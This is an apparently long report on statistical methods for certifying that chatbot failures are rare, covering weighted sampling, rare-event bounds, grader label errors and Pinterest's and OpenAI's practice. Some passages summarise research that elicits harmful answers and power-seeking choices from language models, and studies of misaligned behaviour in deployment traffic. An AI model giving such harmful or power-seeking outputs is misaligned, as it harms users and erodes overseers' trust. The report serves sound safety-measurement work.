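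The published simulation measures precision using samples of 10,000 from an invented population of 300,000 items, about 0.5% of which are prohibited. Raising the exponent γ from 0 to 1 made the interval about 46% narrower, which would otherwise take about 3.4 times as many labels. Raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. At an exponent of 4, a fifth of the sampled items were prohibited, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1 because a few extreme weights dominated each estimate. The average estimate over 500 trials at that exponent was also 7.5% too high, which Dobi and colleagues attribute to the ratio being unstable when so few items determine it.

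The best exponent depends on how steeply the failure rate rises with the score. In the simulation, the failure rate rose much faster than the score, so exponents between 1 and 2 worked well. If the score equals the probability of failure, the square-root rule gives an exponent of one-half.

Dobi and colleagues also degraded the scores so that they separated prohibited from permitted items less well. Moderate degradation widened the interval by 27% and severe degradation widened it by 63%, but the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true rate. An outdated score therefore makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. When Pinterest updates its score model, it runs the old and new versions side by side and checks that the estimates agree.

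Pinterest's dashboards also show an effective sample size calculated with a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

(Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j², where a_j is the weight of sampled item j.

This equals the sample size when all weights are the same and falls as they become more unequal. But it measures an estimate's precision only when the weights are unrelated to the labels, and risk-based sampling deliberately relates them. For the chatbot sample with Neyman allocation, Kish's formula gives about 2,350, although the estimated failure rate is as precise as one from a simple random sample of 19,800 labeled conversations. In Pinterest's simulation, the figure rose slightly when the scores were severely degraded, even though the interval widened. Pinterest therefore also monitors the number of prohibited items found. Kish's figure is still useful for detecting when a few conversations have very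 large weights.

### Weighted draws in financial audits

Financial auditors face a similar problem, because an error in a large transaction matters more than one in a small transaction. Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, extend confidence sequences to draws with unequal chances, so that the auditor can stop once the interval is narrow enough. The target is the misstated share of the total reported value,

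m* = Σ π_i f_i,

where π_i is transaction i's share of the total value and f_i is the misstated fraction of it. An auditor could use the same formula to estimate the share of a chatbot's messages that are wrong, with π_i as a conversation's share of all messages and f_i as the fraction of its messages that are wrong.

At each step the auditor draws one of the remaining transactions, picking transaction i with a chosen probability q_i, examines it, and calculates Z = π_i f_i / q_i. The expected value of Z is the misstatement still to be found, as a share of the total value. If the total misstatement is m, this expected value equals m minus the misstatement already found. For each candidate value of m, the auditor starts with an imaginary fortune of 1 and bets against that equality. By Ville's inequality, the values of m whose fortunes are still below 20 form a 95% interval.

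When they have no predictions of f_i, Shekhar and colleagues draw transactions in proportion to their value, so one worth $1,000,000 is a thousand times as likely to be drawn next as one worth $1,000. When they have accurate predictions, they draw in proportion to value times prediction. Unreliable predictions make this inefficient, because a badly misstated transaction with a low prediction would produce a huge Z. The auditor must keep each bet small enough that no outcome can make the fortune negative, and smaller bets take more draws to rule out a candidate value.

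If the predictions may be unreliable, the auditor can keep drawing by value and use the predictions to reduce the noise in Z. The auditor adjusts Z by a multiple of the difference between the drawn transaction's prediction and the average prediction expected from that draw. This difference averages zero, so the adjustment adds no bias. The auditor sets the multiple from earlier results, and it shrinks towards zero if the predictions turn out to be uninformative.

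In simulations, sampling by value gave narrower intervals than sampling uniformly in all four settings tested, especially when a few transactions made up much of the total. Accurate predictions further reduced the number of transactions the auditor had to examine. The main experiments used invented transactions, including some with predictions made to fall within 10% of the truth, so they don't show how well a real company's predictions would work.

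### Logs that have already lost part of the traffic

Many systems discard part of their traffic to save storage. Suppose the logging software kept every flagged conversation and a random tenth of the rest. The stored log would contain 1,090,000 conversations, about 10,100 of them failures. A simple random sample from it would give an estimated failure rate of 0.93%, more than eight times the true rate. The auditor can correct this bias if the software records the probability that it kept each stored conversation. The auditor multiplies that probability by the conversation's chance of being selected for the audit, then weights its label by the inverse of the product.

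OpenTelemetry's *TraceState*, a specification still in development, describes how to record these probabilities. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for collecting data about the operation of software. It records each operation, such as a database query, as a *span*, and groups all the spans caused by one request into a *trace*. Each trace has a random 56-bit number R. A component that keeps spans with probability p calculates the threshold

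T = (1 − p) × 2^56

and keeps a span if R is at least T. It then stores T with the span. According to OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling*, anyone can recover p from the threshold and calculate the *adjusted count*, 1/p, which is the number of original spans that the stored one represents. At a sampling probability of 25%, the adjusted count is 4.

Using the same R throughout a trace also keeps more traces complete. OpenTelemetry gives the example of three services that keep all, 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their spans. Any R high enough for the service that keeps the fewest spans is high enough for the other two, so 1 trace in 1,000 is complete. If the services decided independently, only 1 in 10,000 would be complete, which matters to an auditor who needs to see an agent's whole run.

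Data may pass through several more rounds of sampling before it reaches storage. Any stage that changes the sampling probability has to update the threshold. If a later stage keeps half of the spans that an earlier one kept at 10%, it must record 5%. A later stage can't raise the probability, because the discarded spans are gone. If a stage doesn't know the probability, it has to erase the threshold so that nobody assumes the span has a valid weight.

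If the software keeps only the first 100 conversations of each minute, the later ones have no chance of selection, and no weighting can make the stored conversations represent them. Even with correct thresholds, spans from the same trace tend to be kept or dropped together, so the auditor has to treat each trace as a cluster when calculating the standard error.

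## Rare failures

Weighting can correct for unequal chances of selection, but it can't help with a failure so rare that the sample contains no example of it. The auditor then knows only how many items were labeled clean, and needs an enormous number of them to put a very low upper limit on the failure rate.

### The rule of three

Suppose n conversations drawn at random from a very large log contain no failures. If the failure rate were p, the chance of this would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

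(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is the rule of three. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, so the same limit requires about 50% more labels. Lowering the limit by a factor of ten requires ten times as many labels.

The table gives the number of labels an auditor needs for each limit at 95% confidence, if all of them are clean.

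| Limit on the failure rate | Labels, very large log | Labels, log of 10,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 2,994 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,960 | 29,910 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,600 | 295,100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,996,000 | 2,589,000 |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 29,960,000 | 9,500,000 |

The closed log needs fewer labels because the auditor reads a substantial part of it, but the number is still large. If the log's 10,000,000 conversations include a single failure, a sample of n conversations contains it with probability n/10,000,000, so the auditor has to read 9,500,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. If there are ten failures, a sample covering a fraction f of the log misses them all with probability (1 − f)^10, which falls to 5% when f is about 0.26, or 2.6 million conversations. A reviewer who labels 200 conversations a day, 230 days a year, would need 56 years to label that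 many. With a more realistic 30,000 labels, the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing a failure only if the log contains at least about 1,000 failures.

These figures also assume that the chatbot passes, meaning that the sample contains no failures. A chatbot whose true failure rate is half the limit passes only 22% of the time. To pass 95% of the time, a chatbot needs a failure rate of about a sixtieth of the limit. If the auditor finds one failure, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so an auditor who wants to allow for one failure needs a sample more than 50% larger.

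In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give about 0.003% as the lowest rate they expect to detect. Before checking their forecasts for an OpenAI model, they registered the hypothesis that no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurs in ChatGPT traffic at or above that rate. By the rule of three, finding no cases in 100,000 responses would support the same limit with 95% confidence. When they find K cases of a known misbehaviour among N responses, they estimate its rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), which avoids estimates of exactly zero. For no cases in 100,000 responses, this gives 0.0005%, which is a sixth of the 95% upper limit and so can't be used as a limit itself.

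### The limit set by unflagged traffic

In the example with 698 flagged and 2,302 unflagged conversations, oversampling the flagged ones more than halved the standard error but didn't lower the certified limit, because of the remaining uncertainty about unflagged traffic. If none of the 2,302 unflagged conversations is labeled a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.13% on the failure rate in that stratum. The stratum makes up 99% of the log, so it could still contain up to 12,900 failures, about 0.13% of all traffic. That alone exceeds the 0.1% limit from a simple random sample of 3,000 with no failures.

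A better classifier wouldn't lower the 0.13%. Even if it had flagged every failure in the log, the auditor would still have only 2,302 clean labels as evidence that the unflagged conversations were fine. Reducing the unflagged stratum's contribution to the limit to 0.01% of all traffic would take about 29,700 clean labels, only 1% fewer than it would take with a simple random sample of the whole log.

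Finer scores have the same problem. With a fixed number of labels, raising the chance of selection for some conversations lowers it for others. If the classifier misses a kind of failure entirely, those failures may all be among the conversations the auditor is least likely to read.

Risk scores help the auditor find more failures, which engineers can then study and fix. Dobi and colleagues recommend testing sampling with and without risk scores for a few days before measuring a new policy area. When violations are rare, they treat the number found as the main constraint.

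An auditor could reduce the upper limit by making an assumption about the classifier. Suppose unflagged conversations fail at most a thousandth as often as flagged ones, which is true in the example. The 70 failures among 698 flagged conversations put the flagged failure rate below about 12%, so the unflagged rate would be below 0.012%. The limit for the whole log would then be 0.13%, not far above the true rate of 0.11%. But the 2,302 clean labels from unflagged conversations can't confirm the assumption, because they are also compatible with an unflagged failure rate ten times as high.

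### Testing aircraft software for a million years

Engineers faced the same problem decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Two 1993 papers argued that testing could not show that complex software was this reliable.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure, and one failure would be too few for a reliable estimate.

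They allowed an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. They warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone also has to check whether each answer is correct. A chatbot's log resembles this exception because it contains 10,000,000 completed cases after a month, so the difficulty is judging the answers rather than running the chatbot long enough.

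Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of avoiding long tests. One, used by some engineers, was to track how a program's failure rate fell as they removed bugs, and extrapolate the trend. In one program, the rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six measurements. A line fitted to the logarithms of these rates implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

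Other engineers proposed running three separately written versions of a program and taking a majority vote. If each version fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, at least two will fail on the same execution about three times in a trillion. This assumption of independence was also doubtful. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs, and coincident errors were far more common than independence would predict. Finding no coincident errors would have proved little about highly reliable systems. If coincident errors occurred once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none, and engineers who then assumed independence could underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

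*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that defeats one version of a program is more likely to defeat another. The same problem arises when an operator multiplies a chatbot's failure rate of 1 in 1,000 by a filter's miss rate of 1 in 1,000 and claims one unblocked failure in a million, because a conversation that makes the chatbot fail may well make the filter fail too.

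Littlewood and Strigini's main argument starts with an observer who has no prior opinion about a program's constant failure rate. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

The program therefore has an even chance of running for as long again without failing. The observer would have to watch a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of a billion more. By the same formula, 3,000 clean conversations have an even chance of being followed by another 3,000, but only a 0.03% chance of being followed by another 10,000,000.

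A strong prior opinion would change the answer, but it needs its own evidence. An engineer who tests a program for 1,000 hours can conclude that it will probably run for a million hours only if they more or less believed this before the test. A good record with earlier products adds little evidence. If a development method has succeeded on all n previous projects, the same kind of reasoning gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that it will succeed on the next, or five in six after four successes.

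They advised against relying on software for extreme reliability. They cited British nuclear guidelines under which safety assessments could never assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so a plant also needed separate safety mechanisms.

### Replies to the argument

Many readers took the 1993 papers to mean that nobody can demonstrate failure rates below a fixed number, often 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having said so. They maintain that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence, and that faster computers now allow far more simulated testing. But with millions of simulated tests, the main doubt becomes whether the test equipment is realistic and the program that checks the answers is reliable. An auditor who uses an automatic grader to label the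 whole log faces a similar doubt, because when failures are very rare, even a few false alarms can outnumber them.

Some engineers concluded that they should stop attaching probabilities to software failure. Littlewood and Strigini reply that choosing between certification methods still requires judging which one makes accidents less likely. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* is critical of statistical claims about software, and it cites the international safety standard IEC 61508 on how hard it is to demonstrate extreme reliability by probabilistic testing.

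Bishop (2013) points out in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that aircraft software performs much better than testing can show. If each aircraft had 100 critical systems that each failed catastrophically once in 10,000 hours, the world's airliners would have about 500,000 fatal accidents a year. The actual number was about 40 from all causes.

He proposes counting two further safeguards. Pilots and backup systems prevent most software failures from causing accidents, and engineers fix faults after they appear. In his example, tests show fewer than one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, and one failure in 1,000 leads to an accident, so there is at most one accident in 10 million hours. If engineers have a 10% chance of fixing a fault after each failure, the fault causes ten failures on average before they fix it, however many aircraft are flying. Allowing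 three months for each repair raises the average to 21. Over five years of flying by a growing fleet, those 21 failures would cause about 1.3 accidents per billion hours, which is close to the aircraft target.

The calculation assumes that the software contains only one dangerous fault and that repairs introduce no new ones. Bishop acknowledges that regulators don't accept such arguments and that early passengers may face a higher risk than later ones. The argument is even weaker for chatbots when failures go unnoticed, because engineers can't fix confident false advice that users don't report. Retraining a model to remove one failure may also cause others.

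### Forecasting failures that the sample doesn't contain

A conversation in which the chatbot nearly failed gets the same clean label as one in which failure was almost impossible. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to recover this difference by measuring each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a newly generated reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will usually get a harmless reply, but it is far more worrying than one with a probability of 1 in a billion.

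The method estimates the elicitation probability for each of a few hundred queries, selects the ten highest, and uses them to predict how high the probabilities will go among many more queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that, for large n, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n is multiplied by ten.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 10,000. −ln Q(n) is then 13.8 and 9.2, so the tenfold increase in n multiplies it by two-thirds. Multiplying by two-thirds again gives 6.1, so one query in 10,000 should have a probability above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should have a probability above 1.7%. The forecaster can then combine the predicted probabilities to calculate the chance of at least one failure in a deployment of a given size.

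Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with machine-written queries that asked for harmful information on 19 subjects. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast behaviour on up to 90,000. When they forecast the risk at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the average error for the highest elicitation probability was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed probabilities. The simpler method also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the method based on the top ten.

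Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which a researcher can calculate without generating replies. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues generated at least 100 replies per query and searched them for keywords. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether any query's elicitation probability would exceed one-half. They also asked models multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power, under 100,000 different sets of instructions. Their predictions of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve.

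These forecasts are useful for deciding where to look for problems, but they can't replace a certificate. They rest on *extreme value theory*, which describes the largest values in a big sample. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of these values approaches one of three families, and Jones and colleagues assume the *Gumbel* family. Ten queries can't show that this is the right family, or that the sample reaches far enough into the tail for the theory to apply.

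Suppose the chatbot always fails when a user uploads a certain kind of damaged file, and one conversation in 100,000 includes such a file. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has a 99% chance of containing none of these failures. The forecast would then extend a trend among ordinary conversations and leave out the damaged files. No statistical test on the sampled conversations could reveal the omission.

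The method also assumes that the sampled queries come from the same distribution as those in deployment. An auditor can guarantee this for a closed log by drawing queries from it at random, but must still rely on the tail assumption. The auditor would also need access to the model, and would have to label 300,000 replies if it generated 100 for each of 3,000 queries. The result would describe replies the chatbot might have given, while the certificate covers the replies users received.

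### Estimating very small probabilities with fewer replies

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of replies needed. They first show that checking one reply per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took its most predictable reply to each, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they generated 10,000 replies to each.

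Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*, which works like oversampling flagged conversations. They alter the model to produce harmful replies more often, and generate replies from the altered version. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The weighted average estimates the original model's failure probability without bias, provided the altered model can produce every harmful reply that the original can. With 500 replies, they could estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. Across their tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

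They found that harmless-looking changes of wording can alter a query's failure probability by several orders of magnitude. An auditor who measures only one version of a question may therefore badly misjudge the risk from users who phrase it differently. To see whether their estimates could predict such variation, they collected 25 rewrites of each of 309 requests. They used 30% of these 7,725 queries to forecast the highest failure probabilities among the rest, and the forecasts were accurate. The test was fairly easy, though, because a random split of the rewrites would put versions of nearly every request on both sides. The result doesn't show how well the method would predict failures on new requests.

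Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have, and relies on another language model to judge which replies are harmful. They tested it on single replies to fixed sets of queries, chosen because failures were likely enough to measure. They suggest applying it next to simulated ordinary users, since most everyday queries have a negligible chance of producing the failures they studied.

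## Labels: cost and error

Some labels will be wrong, whether people or a language model assign them, and random sampling doesn't correct the errors. It gives the auditor a valid interval for the share of conversations in the log that the labeler would call failures, which may be very different from the share that actually are failures.

### How label errors change the measured rate

Let θ be the true failure rate, r the share of failures that the labeler catches, and f the *false-positive rate*, the share of good conversations that the labeler wrongly calls failures. A log of N conversations contains θN failures, of which the labeler catches rθN. It also contains (1 − θ)N good conversations, of which the labeler wrongly flags f(1 − θ)N. Adding these and dividing by N gives

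measured rate = rθ + f(1 − θ).

Suppose 0.1% of the 10,000,000 conversations are failures, r is 0.9 and f is 0.1%. The labeler catches 9,000 of the 10,000 failures and wrongly flags 9,990 of the 9,990,000 good conversations. The measured rate is therefore 0.19%, which is 90% too high, even though the labeler labels 99.9% of the conversations correctly. Labeling more conversations doesn't correct this error. With a random sample of 1,000,000, the 95% interval would run from about 0.18% to 0.20% and exclude the true rate.

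For rare failures, false positives distort the measured rate much more than misses do. Dobi and colleagues express the relative error as roughly f/θ − (1 − r + f), where θ is the true failure rate, f is the false positive rate and r is the share of failures the labeler catches. Misses can lower the measured rate by at most 100%, but f/θ has no upper limit as θ shrinks. With the same labeler, the two kinds of error would cancel at a true rate of about 1%, and at 10% the measured rate would be 9% too low. Pinterest therefore writes its grader's instructions to keep false positives low while still catching enough violations. It also treats a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect until it has relabeled the same items and experts have checked the positives that most affect the estimate.

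Missed failures weaken a certificate based on a clean sample. If the true failure rate is θ and the labeler catches a fraction r of failures, the measured rate is at least rθ. So if 3,000 clean labels limit the measured rate to 0.1%, the true rate is below 0.1%/r, which is 0.11% if the labeler catches 90% of failures and 0.2% if it catches half. False positives can't make this certificate wrong, but they make it hard to get. If the labeler wrongly flagged one good conversation in 1,000, a flawless chatbot would have only a 5% chance of a clean sample of 3,000.

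In a small audit, experts can remove most false positives with little work. The labeler in the example would flag about six of the 3,000 sampled conversations, and a panel could review all six. To find the conversations the labeler missed, the panel would have to review the other 2,994 as well.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If the auditor knows r and f, they can solve the formula for the true rate:

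θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for screening tests. In the example, it gives (0.1899% − 0.1%) / 0.899 = 0.1%, which is the true rate.

In practice the auditor has to estimate r and f by comparing the labels with more trustworthy ones. Dobi and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected rate, where m is the measured rate and hats mark estimates:

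Var(θ̂) ≈ [Var(m̂) + θ̂² Var(r̂) + (1 − θ̂)² Var(f̂)] / (r̂ − f̂)².

When failures are rare, θ̂² is tiny, so errors in r̂ have little effect on the corrected failure rate, while errors in f̂ have almost their full effect. Suppose an automatic grader labels the entire log, so that m has no sampling error, and people check 3,000 random good conversations to estimate f. They will find about three false positives on average, which gives f̂ a standard error of 0.058 percentage points and the corrected rate a standard error of 0.064 points. If they had instead looked for failures in a random sample of 3,000 conversations, without using the grader, the standard error would have been 0.058 points. If they find six or more false positives, which has about an 8% chance of happening, f̂ exceeds the measured rate and the corrected rate is negative. Reducing the corrected rate's standard error to 0.01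 points would take about 124,000 checked conversations.

r and f must also apply to the log. A labeler may make more mistakes on long conversations or on those with high risk scores, and a validation set assembled for convenience may contain too few of these. Dobi and colleagues therefore estimate the error rates on a random subsample of the items they already drew for measurement, using the same weights. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate and, as a rule of thumb, applies the correction once the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

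### Combining a grader with human labels

An auditor can pay people to label a small random sample, use an automated grader to label the whole log, or do both. Human labels on a random sample give an unbiased estimate if they are correct, but each one is expensive. Grading the whole log removes sampling error, but the grader's mistakes can throw the estimate off by an unknown amount. An auditor who does both can use the human labels to measure the grader's errors.

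Let G be the share of the log that the grader flags, a the share consisting of failures it missed, and b the share consisting of good conversations it flagged. The true failure rate is then G + a − b. The auditor knows G exactly and estimates a − b from n randomly chosen conversations. If y_i is the human label and g_i the grader's, y_i − g_i is 1 for a miss, −1 for a false positive and 0 otherwise, so the estimate is

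θ̂ = (1/N) Σ g_i (over the whole log) + (1/n) Σ (y_i − g_i) (over the sample).

This is the difference estimator with equal chances of selection, so it is unbiased however accurate the grader is. In the example, the grader flags 0.19% of all conversations (G). If people check a random sample of 3,000 conversations and find three false positives and no misses, the correction is 3/3,000, or 0.10%, and the estimate is 0.19% − 0.10% = 0.09%.

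*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses the same formula, identifies it as the difference estimator from survey sampling, and extends the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. Its main results assume that the labeled and unlabeled cases are drawn independently from one distribution. An appendix covers a random subsample of a fixed population, a setting that fits a closed log.

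When errors and failures are both rare, the grader saves labels only if it makes fewer mistakes than there are failures. The difference y_i − g_i has variance a + b − (a − b)², while a human label alone has variance θ(1 − θ). The squared terms are negligible at low rates, so the grader helps only if a + b is less than θ. A grader that passes every conversation makes one mistake per failure, so it neither helps nor hurts.

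The table shows how many human labels the combined method needs to match the precision of 3,000 human labels alone, for a grader that catches 90% of failures.

| True failure rate | Grader's false-positive rate | Human labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | about 630 |
| 1% | 1% | about 3,280 |
| 1% | 0.1% | about 600 |
| 0.1% | 1% | about 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | about 3,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | about 600 |

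A grader with a 1% false-positive rate cuts the human work by almost four-fifths when one in ten conversations fails, but multiplies that work by ten when one in a thousand fails.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, acknowledge that the original intervals can be worse than those from human labels alone, and propose a version that adapts to the quality of the predictions. It multiplies every g_i in the formula by a weight. With a weight of zero, the grader has no effect, and a weight of one gives the original estimate. With the best weight, the variance is (1 − ρ²) times that of human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones. In the table's fifth row, the best weight is about 0.47, and the number of labels needed falls from 3,300 to about 1,720. In the fourth row it falls from 30,000 to about 2,780, which is only 7% fewer than with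 human labels alone. The auditor has to estimate the weight, and 1,720 random conversations contain only about two failures, so labels from earlier audits would help.

The saving in the last row is real, but an auditor would struggle to demonstrate it. The grader is wrong about only 0.02% of the log, so there is an 89% chance that it agrees with people on all 600 sampled conversations. If it does, the usual formula for the standard error fails, as it does for a clean sample, and an exact limit would show only that the grader missed failures in less than about 0.5% of the log. To show that the misses are below 0.1%, people still have to check about 3,000 conversations, as they would without a grader. The combined method therefore makes it much cheaper to estimate common failures, but does little to help an auditor certify that failures are rare.

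The combined estimate also treats the human labels as correct. If reviewers wrongly flag 0.1% of good conversations, it will be too high by the same amount as an estimate from human labels alone. *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms* (Leipus, 2026) simulates systems in which both the classifier and the human moderators make mistakes. No single configuration was best in every simulation. Sampling suspicious items more heavily could greatly reduce the variance, but it could also add bias when the classifier's error rates or thresholds were poorly suited to the true rate.

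### Choosing which conversations people label

People learn little by checking conversations that the grader has already labeled correctly. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, therefore send a case to people more often when the model is uncertain about it. If conversation i enters the sample independently with probability π_i, each correction y_i − g_i gets the weight 1/π_i, and for a closed log the variance of the estimated rate is

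(1/N²) Σ (y_i − g_i)² (1/π_i − 1), summed over the whole log.

Only conversations that the grader got wrong contribute to this sum, so the auditor wants a high chance of selecting those, but nobody knows in advance which they are. For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès make the chance of selection proportional to the smaller of p and 1 − p, where p is the model's predicted probability. For numerical outcomes, they train a second model to predict the size of the first model's errors.

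If the predicted probabilities are accurate, the yes-or-no rule alone is no more precise than sampling with equal chances, for the same reason that sampling in proportion to a risk score wasn't. A mixture of the two is more precise than either. Zrnic and Candès mix their rule with equal chances, mainly to protect against cases where the model is confident but wrong.

One test of the method used a survey about American politicians' messaging after the 2020 election, with a model that predicted each person's answer from age, education, party and similar details. To estimate approval of Joe Biden's messaging, active selection needed over 85% fewer answers than a plain random sample. It needed only about 25% fewer than a random sample combined with the same predictions, so most of the saving came from the predictions. In an analysis of age and income in census data, it needed over 60% fewer.

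When the model was trained on only ten people, active selection did worse than random selection. Retraining the model after every 100 new answers fixed this, and active selection then needed 30% to 35% fewer answers than random selection with the original model.

Language models make this problem worse because they often overstate their confidence. Li and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o's labels and its reported confidence in each to study political bias in news articles, politeness in online requests and misinformation in headlines. When they selected cases by reported confidence alone, the intervals were often wide. Their robust mixture of this method with uniform sampling was essentially never worse than either method alone in the three tasks. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, also start from the finding that noisy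 uncertainty scores make active selection fragile. They use data to choose the lowest-variance rule from a family of smooth selection rules, and evaluate it on medical images, social-science data and proteins.

GLIDE's *Scientific Validity of ASI for Mean Estimation* tests a software implementation in simulation, using an AI system's hallucination rate as the example. In each of 1,000 trials, the program could reveal about 200 true labels from a pool of 4,400. Its 90% intervals contained the true rate about 90% of the time, however poor the grader was, while intervals computed from the grader's labels alone almost never did. The grader was useful mainly when its correlation with the true labels exceeded 0.4. At a correlation of 0.9, using it was equivalent to more than doubling the number of human labels.

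The true rate in that simulation was 55%, and the program knew exactly how unreliable each of the grader's labels was. In an audit of rare failures, the true rate is far lower and the reliability of each label isn't known exactly. A grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good cases has a correlation of 0.89 with the truth when 55% of cases are failures. The correlation falls to 0.27 when 0.1% of cases are failures, which is well below the level at which GLIDE's test showed much benefit.

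### Cost and accuracy at Pinterest

Pinterest uses language models to label its daily sample of viewed content. Dobi and colleagues report that the models label over a million items per day, at less than a tenth of the cost of human review and about 15 times as fast. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) reports less than a thirtieth of the cost and ten times the speed, but it compares the models with a majority vote of three people.

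Pinterest measures accuracy by scoring both graders and ordinary reviewers against a *gold set* of reference cases labeled by its specialists. Dobi and colleagues state that the grader came within about 3.2% of a human reviewer's accuracy and 0.5% of the reviewer's F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flagged items that are violations. These numbers match GPT-4.1's results in Tian and colleagues' table of adult-content labels, where GPT-4.1 caught 9 percentage points more of the violations than a single reviewer but had a false-positive rate 20 points higher. The gap in false-positive rates would matter most to an auditor of rare failures, but it barely shows in the F1 score because about half of the gold set is violations.

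The 20 points don't apply to ordinary content either. The gold set deliberately includes many difficult cases, so a grader will make more mistakes on it than on typical posts. The gold set is useful for comparing graders, but an auditor needs a random sample of the traffic to estimate r and f for the correction.

Changing the grader's instructions can greatly change its error rates. With one prompt, GPT-5's false-positive rate was 0.5 points lower than a single reviewer's, but its detection rate for violations was also 10.3 points lower. With another, its false-positive rate was 16.5 points higher than the reviewer's and its detection rate was 13.5 points higher. A company could therefore raise or lower its measured failure rate by editing the prompt, even if its traffic stayed the same.

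More recent models also differ from each other. In one of two policy areas, Dobi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 percentage points fewer violations than a single human reviewer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 points more. A majority vote of three language-model labels came within 1.8 F1 points of a single reviewer in that area and within 0.6 points in the other. Three human reviewers voting together beat a single reviewer by 3.4 and 2.7 points, so a single reviewer's labels are a flawed standard.

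Pinterest keeps checking its grader after launch. People label a random subset of the daily sample, and the company tests the grader on new gold-set items to see whether it handles new kinds of content. Pinterest also repeats an old test with the same model, prompt and items. If the score changes, the cause must be technical, because the content hasn't changed.

### OpenAI's estimates of mental-health emergencies

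In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health emergency. It defined the signs with advice from clinicians and measured how often they appeared in production traffic. It estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can greatly affect the estimates. It also expected the estimates to change, perhaps materially, as it improved its definitions and methods and as users' behaviour changed.

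Under the label-error formula, a measured rate of 0.07% would correspond to a true rate of about 0.02% if the detection method caught 90% of affected users and wrongly flagged 0.05% of the others. If it caught only half of affected users and wrongly flagged nobody, the true rate would be 0.14%.

Rates per user are especially sensitive to false positives, because each message is another chance for one. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one message in 50,000, independently of the others, and a user counts as affected after a single flag. Someone who sends 35 messages a week then has a 0.07% chance of being counted by mistake that week, which equals the published figure for psychosis and mania. OpenAI could reduce this risk by having people check a random sample of the flagged users, and it would need to check unflagged users to learn how many affected users it had missed.

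### When reviewers disagree

Experts disagree on how to label some conversations even after careful reading, although this report has so far assumed that a careful enough reviewer could find the correct label for every conversation. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether replies in its mental-health tests were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

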